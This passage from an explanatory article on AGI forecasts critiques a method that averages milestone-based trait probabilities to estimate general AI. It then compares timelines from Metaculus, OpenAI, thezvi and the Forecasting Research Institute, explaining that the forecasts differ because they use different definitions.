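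After all seven milestones, the nine traits' probabilities average 83.4 per cent, from which Lara and colleagues wrongly conclude that artificial general intelligence will come with a probability of 83 per cent. Two of the traits had no evidence and stayed at 50 per cent. If general intelligence requires all nine traits, it can't be more likely than the least likely one, so by their own figures its probability is at most 50 per cent. If the traits were also independent, its probability would be the product of all nine, or about 14 per cent.

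The method also can't take account of unfavourable evidence, since every milestone on the list is a success. Most of the milestones are games won by specialised programs. Even a correct calculation would give only the chance that general intelligence will arrive someday. Lara and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't provide a date, and it couldn't show that general intelligence had already arrived. However, the approach usefully sets out its assumptions in a table, where a critic can change them and recalculate.

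### The twenty-year forecast

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reported that optimists expected a singularity in about twenty years. About four years remain, and the forecast no longer looks especially optimistic. In July 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he lists several ways it could be wrong.

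Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median dates for general AI of 2050 from its experts and 2047 from forecasters with strong records, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

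Much of the gap exists because the groups are predicting different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI lags could delay the date by decades. Recursive self-improvement requires skill in only one field. The institute's question is whether most members of the panel will agree that general AI exists, so answering it doesn't require an intelligence test.
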